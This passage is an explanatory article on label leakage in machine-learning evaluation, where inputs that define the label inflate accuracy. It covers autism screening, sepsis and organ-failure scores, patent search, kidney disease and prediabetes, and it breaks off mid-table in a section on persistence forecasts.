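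Their second dataset is better evidence, with 1,033 children of whom 102 were non-spectrum. The eight items reached 94% there, the 21 discarded items 95% and all 29 items 99%. The eight items therefore carry most of the information, but so do the discarded ones. Leaving out the milder autism-spectrum group, whose cases are difficult, had made the task much easier. When Bone and colleagues put that group back in, the eight items fell to 83% and the full set to 90%.

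Like the original, the re-analysis is limited by its use of the ADOS classification as the label. Bone and colleagues had clinical diagnoses for most of the second dataset and, according to the abstract, also aimed to predict them.

### What agreement with the full test can show

Shortening a test is a good aim. If clinicians accept the full ADOS and want a quicker version that gives the same results, agreement with the full ADOS is the right measure of success, even though the two versions share items. The ADI-R is the more promising candidate for shortening, because an interviewer can ask some of its questions without the rest. A convincing experiment would be to give people only the short version and compare the results with a separate full assessment. Neither of the 2012 papers did this.

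This defence does not help the AQ-10 models. They use all ten answers, so they shorten nothing.

Even if shortening succeeded completely, it would show only that a child would get the same result from the short test as from the long one, and the long one makes mistakes. Among 3,144 children who had both a current ADOS assessment and a clinical diagnosis, the test's spectrum cut-off identified over 95% of the autistic children but correctly ruled out autism in only 63% to 73% of the others. A short version that matched it perfectly would wrongly flag the same 27% to 37% of non-autistic children, and any mismatch would probably add errors. The 2012 announcement on the Wall Lab's page *Use of Machine Learning to Shorten Screening and Diagnosis of Autism* went further than the evidence when it described a strategy that could greatly reduce the time and complexity of diagnosis.

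*Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism* (Duda, Kosmicki and Wall, 2014) compared the eight-item model with clinicians' best-estimate diagnoses as well as with ADOS results, using data from 2,616 children, 283 of them not on the spectrum. Against the clinical diagnoses, sensitivity was 97.1% and specificity 83.3%. This is more informative than 100% agreement with the ADOS, but clinicians usually take the ADOS into account when they make such a diagnosis, so some overlap between the label and the model's inputs remains. The item scores also still came from full sessions, so the study does not answer the objection about time.

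The choice of comparison group also matters. *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders*, a 2020 study of the ADOS module for adolescents and adults, included 385 people with autism and 288 whom clinicians had suspected of having it but who had another diagnosis or none. Clinics have to tell these two groups apart. Five items performed about as well as the full ADOS, which reasonably supports building a shorter instrument around them.

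### Canvas Dx and specialist diagnosis

The company Cognoa turned this line of research into a product that replaced the examiner's scores with new sources of information. *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism* (2017) describes two screening tools, neither of which requires a full examination. One is a short questionnaire for parents, based on behaviours that the ADI-R covers, and the other looks for behaviours from the ADOS in home videos. The final device, Canvas Dx, adds a questionnaire for the child's clinician. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development has caused concern, and it returns a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

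Its main trial compared these results with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children, 29% of whom were autistic. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, reports a positive predictive value of 80.8%, meaning that about four in five children with a positive result were autistic. The negative predictive value was 98.3%, so almost all the children with a negative result were not autistic. But about 68% of the children in the trial got no result, so the predictive values describe only the remaining third, whose cases were clear enough for the device to classify.

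The main difference from the AQ-10 studies is that this trial could have produced poor results. Some overlap is unavoidable, because specialists diagnose autism from behaviour, which the questionnaires and videos also cover. But the specialist's diagnosis isn't calculated from a parent's answers, and specialists disagreed with about one in five positive results.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the device in 2021 and cleared it again in 2025. In 2023, Cognoa adjusted the thresholds so that more children would get a result, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, a 2025 study by Sollis, Wall and Washington. Data from ordinary use with 254 children suggest that this worked. According to the summary in *Systematic Review of Autism in Women*, 63% of them got a result, with a positive predictive value of 92.4% and a negative predictive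 value of 97.6%.

The higher positive predictive value is not good evidence that the device had become more accurate. Among the children with a result, sensitivity was 99.1% and specificity 81.6%. Together, the four percentages imply that about 69% of these children were autistic. If only half had been autistic, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of 84%, close to the trial's.

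That still left 37% without an answer. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, a 2026 study in a developmental paediatrics clinic, says that the device's report now sorts indeterminate cases into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. This gives the clinician some guidance, but it is a weaker statement than a diagnosis, and the predictive values do not apply to it.

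Sollis, Wall and Washington also returned to the toddler checklist, whose answers define the label in the public file. They tested short sets of its items against clinicians' diagnoses of a separate group of children, and the items still had predictive value. The checklist answers were legitimate inputs in this test because the label was a clinician's diagnosis.

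## Organ-failure scores and patent search, where networks relearned a known rule

Anyone can check the autism file by adding up the ten answers and comparing the total with the label. This check is harder when a dataset's makers have not published their labelling rule, or when a company supplies a model without its training data. Hagmann and Riezler designed a statistical test for both situations. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, they tried it on scoring organ failure in intensive care and searching for earlier patents, two tasks whose labelling rules they already knew.

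### An illness defined by thresholds

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. According to *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders*, a 2025 study of sepsis models, no test can confirm it, so doctors and researchers rely on definitions agreed by expert panels. Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition, requires organ failure and a suspected or confirmed infection. In practice, organ failure usually means at least two points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems by applying thresholds to routine measurements.

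The liver score depends only on bilirubin, a waste product that a damaged liver clears too slowly. The kidney score is the higher of two values, one for creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood) and one for the day's urine output.

| Score | Liver: bilirubin (mg/dl) | Kidney: creatinine (mg/dl) | Kidney: urine (ml per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 1.2 | up to 1.2 | over 500 |
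| 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.9 | – |
| 2 | 1.9 to 5.9 | 1.9 to 3.4 | – |
| 3 | 5.9 to 11.9 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 200 to 500 |
| 4 | over 11.9 | over 4.9 | up to 200 |

Software can apply these rules to millions of hospital records, which makes them a convenient source of labels. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) cites a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one took their labels from rules such as Sepsis-3, and the models often received the measurements in those rules as inputs. Such a model may later have to work without some of those measurements. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, large clinical datasets frequently lack measurements needed to calculate SOFA.

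### The test, step by step

The test uses generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

A curve can take almost any shape, including a close approximation of a staircase such as the bilirubin thresholds. People can also look at each curve and see what its feature contributes. For a numerical label, the measure of fit is

D² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always predicting the average)

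A D² of 0% means the model does no better than predicting the average, and 100% means it reproduces every label.

The researcher first picks some candidate features, fits a model to every subset of them and looks for the subset with the highest D². If several subsets come close to 100%, the researcher chooses the one with the simplest curves. The researcher then adds the remaining features to the chosen model. If the added features' curves all flatten to zero, which is called nullification, the test classes the features in the chosen subset as defining inputs.

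A merely strong predictor would fail the second step, because it leaves some variation for other features to explain.

For the liver score, Hagmann and Riezler used the records of 620 patients from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. Their five candidate features were bilirubin, two liver enzymes, a measure of blood clotting and cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps. Every subset that included bilirubin explained 100% of the variation in the score, and the simplest of these models used bilirubin alone. Its curve rose in steps at the official thresholds. The other four features together explained 26% of the variation, and their curves were flat once bilirubin was in the model.

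### Testing a finished network

The same procedure works on a model whose workings and training data are unknown. The researcher runs the model on test inputs, records its predictions and uses them in place of the labels in both steps. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, in which a simple "student" model learns to imitate a complicated "teacher".

Hagmann and Riezler trained a seven-layer neural network, the teacher, to predict the liver score from 45 measurements, using 323,404 time points from the 620 patients. It was right on 98.1% of another 80,671 time points. A student model that received only bilirubin accounted for 99% of the variation in the teacher's predictions. Four other measurements explained 70% of that variation when bilirubin was left out, but none of it when bilirubin was included. The teacher had learned the bilirubin table, which a few lines of code could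 have applied without error.

The 2023 paper repeated the experiment with 43 measurements and a new network, which scored 97% on the test data and 99.7% on the training data. Hagmann and colleagues treat such a small gap as a reason to look for inputs that define the outcome, although developers usually find it reassuring because it suggests that a model has not overfitted.

They also trained a network without bilirubin as a control. Its student explained 34% of the variation in the network's predictions without bilirubin and 39% with it, and adding bilirubin did not flatten the other features' curves. The test therefore does not flag every network that predicts this label.

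The control network's accuracy was 76%. The original network's accuracy fell to 76.3% when Hagmann and colleagues replaced every bilirubin value in the test data with the average. It then predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and about 76% of the true scores were 0. It had almost completely stopped recognising damaged livers, but it was still right about the healthy ones, which made up most of the data. The control network was no more accurate than always predicting 0, although it may still have ranked patients usefully. An AUROC would have measured that ranking better.

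### The kidney score, which two inputs define

The kidney score is harder to represent because it takes the higher of two values, while an additive model sums them. Suppose the creatinine curve contributes 4 points above 4.9 mg/dl and the urine curve contributes 4 points below 200 ml. Patients with one of these problems get the correct score, but a patient with both gets 8 points instead of 4. The fitted curves can therefore only approximate the rule. Hagmann and Riezler's proof of nullification assumes that an additive model can represent the rule, so it doesn't cover this case.

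The test still identified creatinine and urine output fairly clearly as the inputs that define the kidney score. Together they reached a D² of 95%, compared with 25% for the other four candidates, whose curves went flat once the two defining inputs were included. The urine curve closely followed the official steps, but the creatinine curve followed them less well because few patients had high creatinine and normal urine output, the combination needed to isolate creatinine's effect. A neural network trained on the kidney score reached 92.2% accuracy, and the test traced its predictions to the same two inputs.

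Hagmann and Riezler could read 95% as a sign of a defining rule because they already knew the rule. Without that knowledge, the remaining 5% could mean that an additive model cannot express the rule, that a defining input is not among the candidates, or that the features predict the outcome very well without defining it. The test requires a D² "close to 1" but sets no cut-off. Tutorial slides by Riezler and Hagmann add terms for pairs of features to the model, which would let it represent the kidney rule. But 45 features form 990 pairs, so a full search would need far more data.

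### Patent search

An invention must be new to earn a patent, so examiners search earlier patents for anything that already describes it. To train a search system, developers need examples of relevant documents, and dataset makers often infer relevance from citations. Hagmann and Riezler used a dataset that pairs Japanese patents with English documents and grades relevance by a fixed rule:

- 0 if there is no citation
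- 1 if the inventor cited the document
- 2 if the patent examiner cited it
- 3 if it belongs to the same patent family, meaning that it covers the same invention at another patent office

The inputs were two measures of similarity between the texts and three yes-or-no columns, one for each kind of link. In the first step of the test, the three columns alone reproduced the grades perfectly. The similarity measures explained 62% of the variation in the grades on their own, but added nothing once the columns were included.

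For the neural network experiments, Hagmann and Riezler simplified the label to "relevant" if any of the three links existed. They scored the networks by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of relevant documents found).

| Links in training | Links in testing | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 100% |
| Inventor and examiner citations | Same | nearly 100% |
| Inventor citations | Same | 83% |
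| None | None | 75.9% |
| All three | None | 0% |

In the table, the network that used all three links dropped by 100 points when it lost them. Its score was inflated by that amount if its task is to search on behalf of a new application that nobody has examined. The network trained without links scored only 24 points below the best network with them. A developer who gave up the perfect score would therefore still have had a useful system, because text similarity contains a good deal of information about relevance.

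The fall to 0%, meaning the network found no relevant documents, depends partly on how Hagmann and Riezler removed the links. They set the three columns to zero, which is also the code for "not cited". A system that marked unknown links as unknown might have done better. But a new application has no examiner citations yet, so a database that records citations only as yes or no would show the same zeros.

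This is the same failure as in the liver experiment, but the score there fell only to 76% because the two experiments used different measures. F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting irrelevant documents. Each query has roughly 212 documents, 200 of them irrelevant, so a system that rejected everything would have an accuracy of about 94%.

The result for inventor citations is harder to judge. Hagmann and Riezler call it a case of partial circularity, because the citations determine some of the labels while the text measures still contribute to the rest. They consider examiner citations illegitimate if the system is meant to help the examiner, because those citations don't exist until the examiner has searched. Inventor citations are available before the search, but the rule counts every document the inventor cited as relevant, so some of the rise from 75.9% to 83% comes from returning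 documents the examiner could already find listed in the application.

### The 2010 patent competition

Hagmann and Riezler took the idea of using citations as inputs from an entry in the CLEF-IP 2010 competition. Participants received up to 2,000 patent applications and had to find the relevant earlier patents in a large European collection. Piroi explains in the organisers' overview, *CLEF-IP 2010*, that they derived the relevance labels automatically from examiners' search reports and extended them through patent families. The organisers removed the citation records from the applications, but applicants often mention earlier patents by number in their descriptions, and those numbers stayed in the text.

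In *Applying the KISS Principle*, Magdy and Jones of Dublin City University report extracting 2,307 usable citations from 771 patent applications. They ranked these above the results of an ordinary text search. This raised mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top, from 0.12 to 0.20, and the entry came second out of 25. Recall, usually the main aim in patent search, rose much less, from 57% to 62%. The citations alone included only 12% of the relevant documents.

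Magdy and Jones acknowledged the problem, describing the numbers as "part of the answer within the question" and the resulting precision as misleadingly high. Their text search without citations came third on the measure they preferred, so the citations affected the score more than the ranking. The winning team, from Humboldt University in Berlin, also extracted citations and reached 0.26. The 23 entries outside the top two scored between 0.007 and 0.14.

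There is a good case that this input was legitimate. Magdy, Lopez and Jones, in *Simple vs. Sophisticated Approaches for Patent Prior-Art Search*, note that European patent rules require applicants to supply such citations, so an examiner normally has them when the search begins. The labels also differed from those in Hagmann and Riezler's dataset. They came mainly from examiners' citations, and examiners leave out a large proportion of the documents that applicants list. An applicant's citation was therefore strong evidence that a document was relevant, but it did not make the document relevant by definition.

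Even so, the citations hid differences between the search methods, much as a defining input hides the value of other features. Magdy and colleagues compared the top two systems on 1,348 English applications, giving both the same extracted citations. On the 728 applications with citations, both systems scored nearly twice as high as on the rest, and the simple Dublin method did as well as the far more elaborate winner. On the 620 without citations, the elaborate method was significantly better, a difference that a single average over all the applications would have obscured. A later paper, *Patent Query Reduction using Pseudo Relevance Feedback*, used the Dublin method as its baseline and reported better results without using citations.

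### What the test can miss

Hagmann and colleagues also applied the test to Sepsis-3 itself, and it missed half of the definition. Suspected infection alone reached a D² of 98%, while the SOFA score's curve went flat, even though the definition requires at least two SOFA points. The test missed this requirement because SOFA scores rarely fell below 2 among observations with an infection. Only 522 of those 28,122 observations did, so infection almost always meant sepsis in these data.

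This is probably common in intensive care, where most patients have some organ failure. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) studied the same unit and found a SOFA score of at least 2 in 89.5% of the daily assessments in which doctors judged that the patient did not have sepsis. A feature with a flat curve therefore adds nothing in that dataset but may still be part of the rule. Missing the input did little harm here, since SOFA and four other measurements together explained only 6% of the variation once suspected infection was removed. It could matter much more on an ordinary ward, where fewer patients have failing organs.

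The choice of candidate features is another weak point. Five features have 31 possible subsets, but 45 have about 35 trillion, too many to try, so Hagmann and Riezler shortlist the features that correlate most strongly with the label. This works for bilirubin, where higher is always worse. But an older set of criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response counts a temperature below 36°C or above 38°C. Under such a rule, high and low values can cancel out in a linear correlation, so a defining input might never reach the shortlist.

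The test also works only when the label follows a nearly exact rule. If a panel of doctors sets the label using both a blood test and their own judgement, no subset of features will come close to 100%, and the first step will find nothing. The blood test could still inflate a model's score considerably, as inventor citations may have done in the patent data.

The test also cannot establish why a feature determines the label. Hagmann and colleagues argue that only defining inputs nullify other strong predictors, but a column that copied the diagnosis after the event would do the same. That would be leakage from the future, which might need a different remedy. The test can show which columns need an explanation, but someone who knows how the data arose has to distinguish the two cases.

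Older medical work on incorporation bias had already discussed the problem, although the 2023 paper states that the literature had not. The paper's new contribution is a way to detect the overlap from a model's predictions alone. Its medical demonstrations all use data from the one unit in Mannheim, so it is unclear how well the test works on messier records.

### Labels from doctors' judgements

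The simplest remedy is to remove the defining inputs, but this can discard measurements that doctors need. Hagmann and colleagues suggest keeping them and training the model to forecast future measurements, such as tomorrow's bilirubin and creatinine. Ordinary software would then apply the official definition to the forecasts, so the model would not have to learn a known rule. They warn that predicting a later label is not enough, because measurements change slowly and datasets often fill gaps by repeating the last value.

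The other remedy is to get the label from a different source. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of science. To test the law of the lever on a balanced seesaw, someone needs the weights of the people sitting on it. A beam balance works by the same law, so weighing them on one would assume what is being tested, but weighing them on a spring scale would not.

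In this study, a questionnaire served the same purpose as the spring scale. Each afternoon for about a year, senior doctors in the Mannheim unit used a tablet to record their opinion of every patient, choosing one of five working diagnoses from no sepsis to septic shock. The study covered 620 patients, of whom 200 developed sepsis on or after their second day in the unit. The models received 42 routine measurements, including several that SOFA uses. These were legitimate inputs because no formula used them to calculate the doctors' answers.

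The best model reached an AUROC of 0.84 four hours before doctors first recorded sepsis, 0.82 between eight and 12 hours before, and 0.67 a day before. Two earlier studies that took their labels from clinical rules had reported about 0.83 at intervals close to eight to 12 hours. If overlap with the rule had greatly inflated those earlier results, one might expect the new model to score much lower. Its similar score suggests that the inflation is smaller in forecasts than in the liver experiment, where the model only had to recognise the current score. The evidence is weak because the studies differed in their patients, labels and amounts of data, and one of them predicted septic shock instead of sepsis.

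The new labels also led to results that the official rule would have excluded. In SOFA, a low platelet count and high creatinine both indicate organ failure. In Schamoni and colleagues' linear model, a high platelet count raised the predicted risk of sepsis and high creatinine lowered it. Schamoni and colleagues cite medical research that supports the platelet finding. The creatinine result is less convincing because the model also received the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine. When two inputs are so closely related, the weight on creatinine can differ in sign from creatinine's overall effect.

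### Independence or noise?

Schamoni and colleagues compared the doctors' daily labels with labels calculated from Sepsis-3. Cohen's kappa was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hagmann and Riezler take this low figure as a sign that little circularity remains. But labels chosen by coin toss would agree with Sepsis-3 even less, so low agreement alone cannot show that a label is good.

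On six days, a second doctor also assessed the same patients independently, 127 in all, and the doctors' agreement on whether a patient had sepsis was 0.94 on a similar scale. With labels this consistent, carelessness or guesswork cannot explain most of the disagreement with Sepsis-3. The doctors could still share a mistaken habit, since only three took part and all worked in the same unit. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the agreement look better than it would elsewhere.

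Their larger study of the same survey shows that the figure of 0.34 overstates the labels' independence. Across whole stays in intensive care, agreement between the doctors and Sepsis-3 on whether a patient ever had sepsis was between 0.63 and 0.65. Agreement on when sepsis began was only fair. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which is crucial for an early warning but doesn't mean the doctors had a different illness in mind. These figures are not strictly comparable with 0.34, because the larger study included patients who already had sepsis when they arrived, and the official criteria detected those cases more reliably.

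The definition probably also influenced the doctors. They could see the same laboratory values that SOFA uses, and Sepsis-3 had appeared a few months before the survey began. Schamoni and colleagues report that the doctors were told to use expert judgement instead of strictly following guidelines, whereas Lindner and colleagues report that they were given no instructions. Filling in the questionnaire may also have changed care, since five of six senior doctors interviewed afterwards said it had influenced how they assessed and treated patients.

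The doctors' labels are therefore neither a copy of the rule nor random noise, but they could still be wrong, which is why Lindner and colleagues call them working diagnoses. The doctors agreed only slightly on whether a patient had a suspected infection, which is surprising given how well they agreed on sepsis, an illness that infection causes. A stronger check would compare both sets of labels with evidence that was used for neither, such as laboratory culture results that came back after the doctors recorded their opinions.

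## Kidney disease models and the tests that define the disease

Creatinine, one of the two measurements behind SOFA's kidney score, also helps define chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function that affects more than 850 million people. Doctors diagnose it mainly with two tests. One uses the creatinine in a blood sample to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), or how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. The other measures albumin, a protein that healthy kidneys keep out of the urine. Under the international guideline, a person has the disease if, for more than three months, eGFR stays below 60 ml per minute or the urine contains at least 30 mg of albumin per gram of creatinine. Some other signs of damage, such as abnormal scans, also count.

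The eGFR comes from a formula. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dl, a widely used version is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

A man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dl has an eGFR of 71 at age 40 and 57 at age 75, so the same blood result puts him below the threshold only at the older age. A model that receives creatinine, age and sex can compute eGFR exactly. Age is therefore part of the labelling rule as well as a real risk factor.

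### Nineteen studies and a 15-point gap

Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies and scored each for three kinds of leakage. "Direct" leakage means that the model received a defining input, such as creatinine, eGFR or urine albumin. "Proxy" leakage means that it received something closely tied to one, such as blood urea, and "temporal" leakage that it received information from after the diagnosis. The score is

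leakage = 2 × direct + proxy + 2 × temporal

where direct and temporal are 0 or 1 and proxy runs from 0 to 2. A total of 3 or more counts as high. The 14 high-leakage studies reported a mean accuracy of 95.5%, and the other five 80.2%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that a considerable part of the reported accuracy probably comes from the clinical definition.

They also ran an experiment, training four kinds of model first without leaked inputs, then with proxies and finally with defining inputs.

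| Model | Accuracy without leaked inputs | With proxies | With defining inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

Adding inputs that define the disease raised accuracy by 1.25 to 7.5 points, about 4 on average, which is far less than 15. The main reason for the difference is that the 19 studies used different data. Eight of them, all in the high-leakage group, used the same public set of 400 patients from India. Models do very well on this set with almost any inputs. The experiment probably used it too, because every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1.25 points, which is what testing on 80 patients, a fifth of the set, would produce. Without any leaked inputs, the four models averaged 95.6%, practically the same as the high-leakage group's mean.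 A study could therefore have reached that group's typical accuracy by using this dataset, even without creatinine.

Accuracy also depends on how many people in the data are ill. One high-leakage study used a dataset from the United Arab Emirates in which 11.4% of patients had the disease, so calling everyone healthy would be 88.6% accurate without any trained model. A low-leakage study from Thailand used data in which 53.7% had reduced kidney function, so giving everyone the same label would be at most 53.7% accurate, about 35 percentage points lower.

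Hossain and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for the gap and take this as evidence of a methodological bias. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out differences between the datasets. The calculation also assumes 19 independent results, but eight of them come from the same 400 people.

One of the five studies in the low-leakage group used the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a defining input. It still counted as low-leakage because direct leakage alone scores only 2, which is below the cut-off. Including it in that group would tend to narrow the gap between the groups. Hossain and colleagues also list age among the few predictors conceptually independent of the diagnostic criteria, although the eGFR formula includes age.

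The experiment, by contrast, may underestimate the effect of the defining inputs, because its models were already so accurate without them that they had little room to improve. Three of the four gained every point they could. In harder data, where a model without the defining inputs might score 80%, adding them could raise the score by up to 20 points. So an estimate of 15 points is too high for the easy dataset, but 4 may be too low for others. Comparing models with and without the defining inputs on one of the harder datasets would give a better estimate.

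### Cases where the overlap mattered little

Researchers in other areas have compared scores with and without an overlap on the same patients, and several found small differences. The reasons vary, and some of these comparisons could hardly have shown a large difference.

Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning*, studied 90 dialysis patients who had surgery to remove overactive parathyroid glands. These glands release a hormone that draws calcium out of bone. After the operation, the bones can absorb calcium so quickly that its level in the blood falls dangerously, a condition called hungry bone syndrome. The best predictor was alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that indicates how actively the body is building bone. But the study's definition of the syndrome included raised alkaline phosphatase after surgery, along with low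 calcium and low phosphate.

Baloi and colleagues therefore relabelled the patients by calcium alone and repeated the analysis. The AUROC of their main model fell from 0.933 to 0.912, and that of alkaline phosphatase alone from 0.958 to 0.929. Both falls were smaller than the usual variation between test subsets. The number of patients labelled with the syndrome fell only from 41 to 39, so the new label was nearly the same as the old one and could not have changed the scores much.

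The two lost cases still show how the overlap worked. All 26 patients with alkaline phosphatase above 300 units before surgery had the syndrome under the original definition, but only 24 did under the calcium definition. The relabelling removed cases from the group in which the model was most confident. Baloi and colleagues had already dropped a yes-or-no feature for levels above 300 units because it worked as a "hard rule".

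A sepsis study reduced the overlap by withholding some test results from the doctors who set the label. *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* (Navalkar, Garnacho-Montero and colleagues, 2026) evaluated SeptiCyte RAPID, a blood test that measures the activity of two genes to distinguish sepsis from inflammation without infection. Three doctors reviewed the records of 419 intensive-care patients and decided as a panel who had had sepsis, without seeing the SeptiCyte result or procalcitonin, another blood marker of infection. They did see vital signs such as temperature and breathing rate.

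A model with the two hidden markers, four vital signs and age reached an AUROC of 0.85, and one with the two markers alone reached 0.83. The other five inputs therefore added at most 0.02, and some of that gain may be genuine, because fever is a sign of infection whether or not the panel knows about it. Several authors work for the test's manufacturer, which has an interest in showing that the test performs well without other inputs, but keeping the test result from the panel is a real safeguard.

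The overlap mattered more in the study's second group, 353 patients in Andalusia. Doctors there knew the laboratory culture results when they labeled patients, and no rule stopped them from diagnosing sepsis from a positive culture alone. The culture results alone reached an AUROC of 0.81. A model that combined them with SeptiCyte and other inputs reached 0.93, compared with 0.84 for SeptiCyte alone. Part of the 0.09 gain is real, because cultures do detect infection, but Navalkar and colleagues advise treating 0.93 as an upper limit.

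The evidence from prediabetes, a stage of raised blood sugar short of diabetes, is harder to interpret. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, reviewed 26 studies and confirmed that three used a blood-sugar measurement both as an input and as a large part of the definition of prediabetes. Excluding the studies with confirmed overlap lowered the median AUROC only from 0.821 to 0.813. But this removed just two of the 22 scores, which would barely move the median however inflated they were.

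Wang and colleagues also found two studies that compared sets of inputs. In one, which was not among the three studies with confirmed overlap, the AUROC was 0.734 both with and without HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. In the other, adding routine blood tests to a panel of molecular markers raised the AUROC from 0.9956 to 0.9989, but there was almost no room to improve. Wang and colleagues warn that neither comparison isolates the effect of overlap, because several inputs differed between the versions. The AUROC changed much more in the one study that tested its model on new patients. That model used photographs of the retina, and its AUROC fell from 0.746 to 0.590 in one outside group and 0.523 in another.

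### Compared with other kinds of leakage

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effects of five common data-handling mistakes. In each of 600 comparisons across eight datasets, Sharma trained the same kind of model twice on the same data split, once correctly and once with the mistake.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC, in points |
|---|---|
| Replacing a category with the average label of its members, test cases included | +2.42 |
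| Choosing features with the help of the test labels | +1.93 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +1.52 |
| Rescaling features with the help of the test data | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians that include the test data | −0.11 |

The three harmful mistakes expose the model to the test labels, and the two harmless ones expose it only to the test features. The effects vary widely around the averages. The first mistake added 9.8 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where a model without the mistake scored about 70, and nothing on a wine dataset where it scored nearly 100.

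The small overlaps in the hungry bone and sepsis studies had effects of similar size, about 2 points each. But Sharma did not test inputs that define the label, and states that features standing in for the label were outside the benchmark's scope. The effect of such features has no typical size. An input that fully determines the label can raise a model's score to 100% from whatever it would otherwise be, a gain of 24 points in the patent experiment. The overlapping inputs in the hungry bone and sepsis studies determined only a small part of the label.

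### How common overlap is

The best broad estimate comes from *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021), which examined 152 medical machine-learning models published in 2018 and 2019. It used PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether a study of a prediction model is likely to give a misleading result. The checklist has about 20 questions, grouped under participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and "yes" always means that the study avoided the problem.

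One question in the outcome group is "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" To answer it, a reviewer has to find out how the study decided who had the disease and check whether any of the model's inputs were part of that decision. The answer is no for a model that uses creatinine to detect kidney disease. Of the 152 models, the answer was yes or probably yes for 90 (59%), no or probably no for eight (5%), and unclear for 54 (36%) because the papers did not include enough information.

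The share of models with an overlap could be anywhere from 5% to 41%, because some papers did not explain their outcome well enough to tell. If those papers resembled the rest, the share would be about 8%. But papers that define their outcome vaguely may be more likely to have an overlap.

Two other PROBAST questions cover related problems. The first is whether all the predictors would be available when someone uses the model, and 77% of the models passed. A creatinine result from the same morning meets this requirement even if it defines the disease. The second is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors, as the sepsis panel did for SeptiCyte. On this question, 41% of the models clearly passed, and the papers gave no information for 52%.

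Overlap is much more common for some diseases than for others. Hossain and colleagues found a defining input in 15 of their 19 kidney studies, whereas Wang and colleagues confirmed an overlap in three of 26 prediabetes studies and suspected it in another four. Creatinine tests are cheap and routine in hospitals, so nearly every dataset that someone might use to predict kidney disease includes creatinine, but a model that predicts death has no comparable input.

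### When is a defining input fair?

The two reviews disagree about measurements taken before the outcome. Hossain and colleagues classify any feature in the diagnostic criteria as direct leakage, regardless of when it was measured. Their high-leakage group includes a study that used creatinine from before the outcome and another that used eGFR and urine albumin from the start of the study. Both received 4 points, the same as the studies that detected existing disease from same-day tests. The argument for this strict rule is that without it, a model can get a high score by repeating the definition.

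Wang and colleagues treat a blood-sugar result as a serious problem if it helps decide whether the same person currently has prediabetes, but they do not automatically count it as an overlap if the study determines the outcome later.

For detecting existing disease, the strict rule of leaving out the tests that define the outcome is sound, and some researchers follow it. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) tried to identify older people in Mexico with a slow walk, weak grip or poor balance, and left the tests of all three out of the inputs. Their best AUROC was 0.751. Age and sex alone reached 0.734, so the blood tests and body measurements added little, a result that including the grip test would have hidden.

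The strict rule excludes too much when applied to forecasts. Low eGFR and high urine albumin are among the best-known warning signs of kidney failure. Kidney specialists combine them with age and sex in a standard equation that estimates a patient's risk of needing dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. A patient's current creatinine does not by definition determine whether they will later need dialysis, and a specialist who ignored it would be giving worse care. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future models use the rate at which eGFR declines, which would count as direct leakage under their own scoring system.

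Even so, an input is not informative about change just because it was measured earlier. By writing "not automatically," Wang and colleagues leave open how to tell a real forecast from one that only applies the disease's definition a little early.

### Forecasting that nothing will change

Kidney function usually changes slowly, so someone with an eGFR of 50 this year will probably still be below 60 next year. A model can predict this without having learned anything about how the disease develops. To measure how much of a model's score comes from this persistence, researchers can score a forecast that nothing will change.

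Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have an eGFR below 60 today. A year later, 190 of them are still below 60, and 30 of the other 800 have fallen below it. A forecast that nobody's status will change is right about 190 people in the first group and 770 in the second, so its accuracy is 96%. A second model makes the same forecast for the first 200 but flags 40 of the other 800, and 15 of those 40 fall below 60.

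| Forecast | Accuracy, all 1,000 | AUROC, all 1,000 | AUROC, the 800 | New cases found, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
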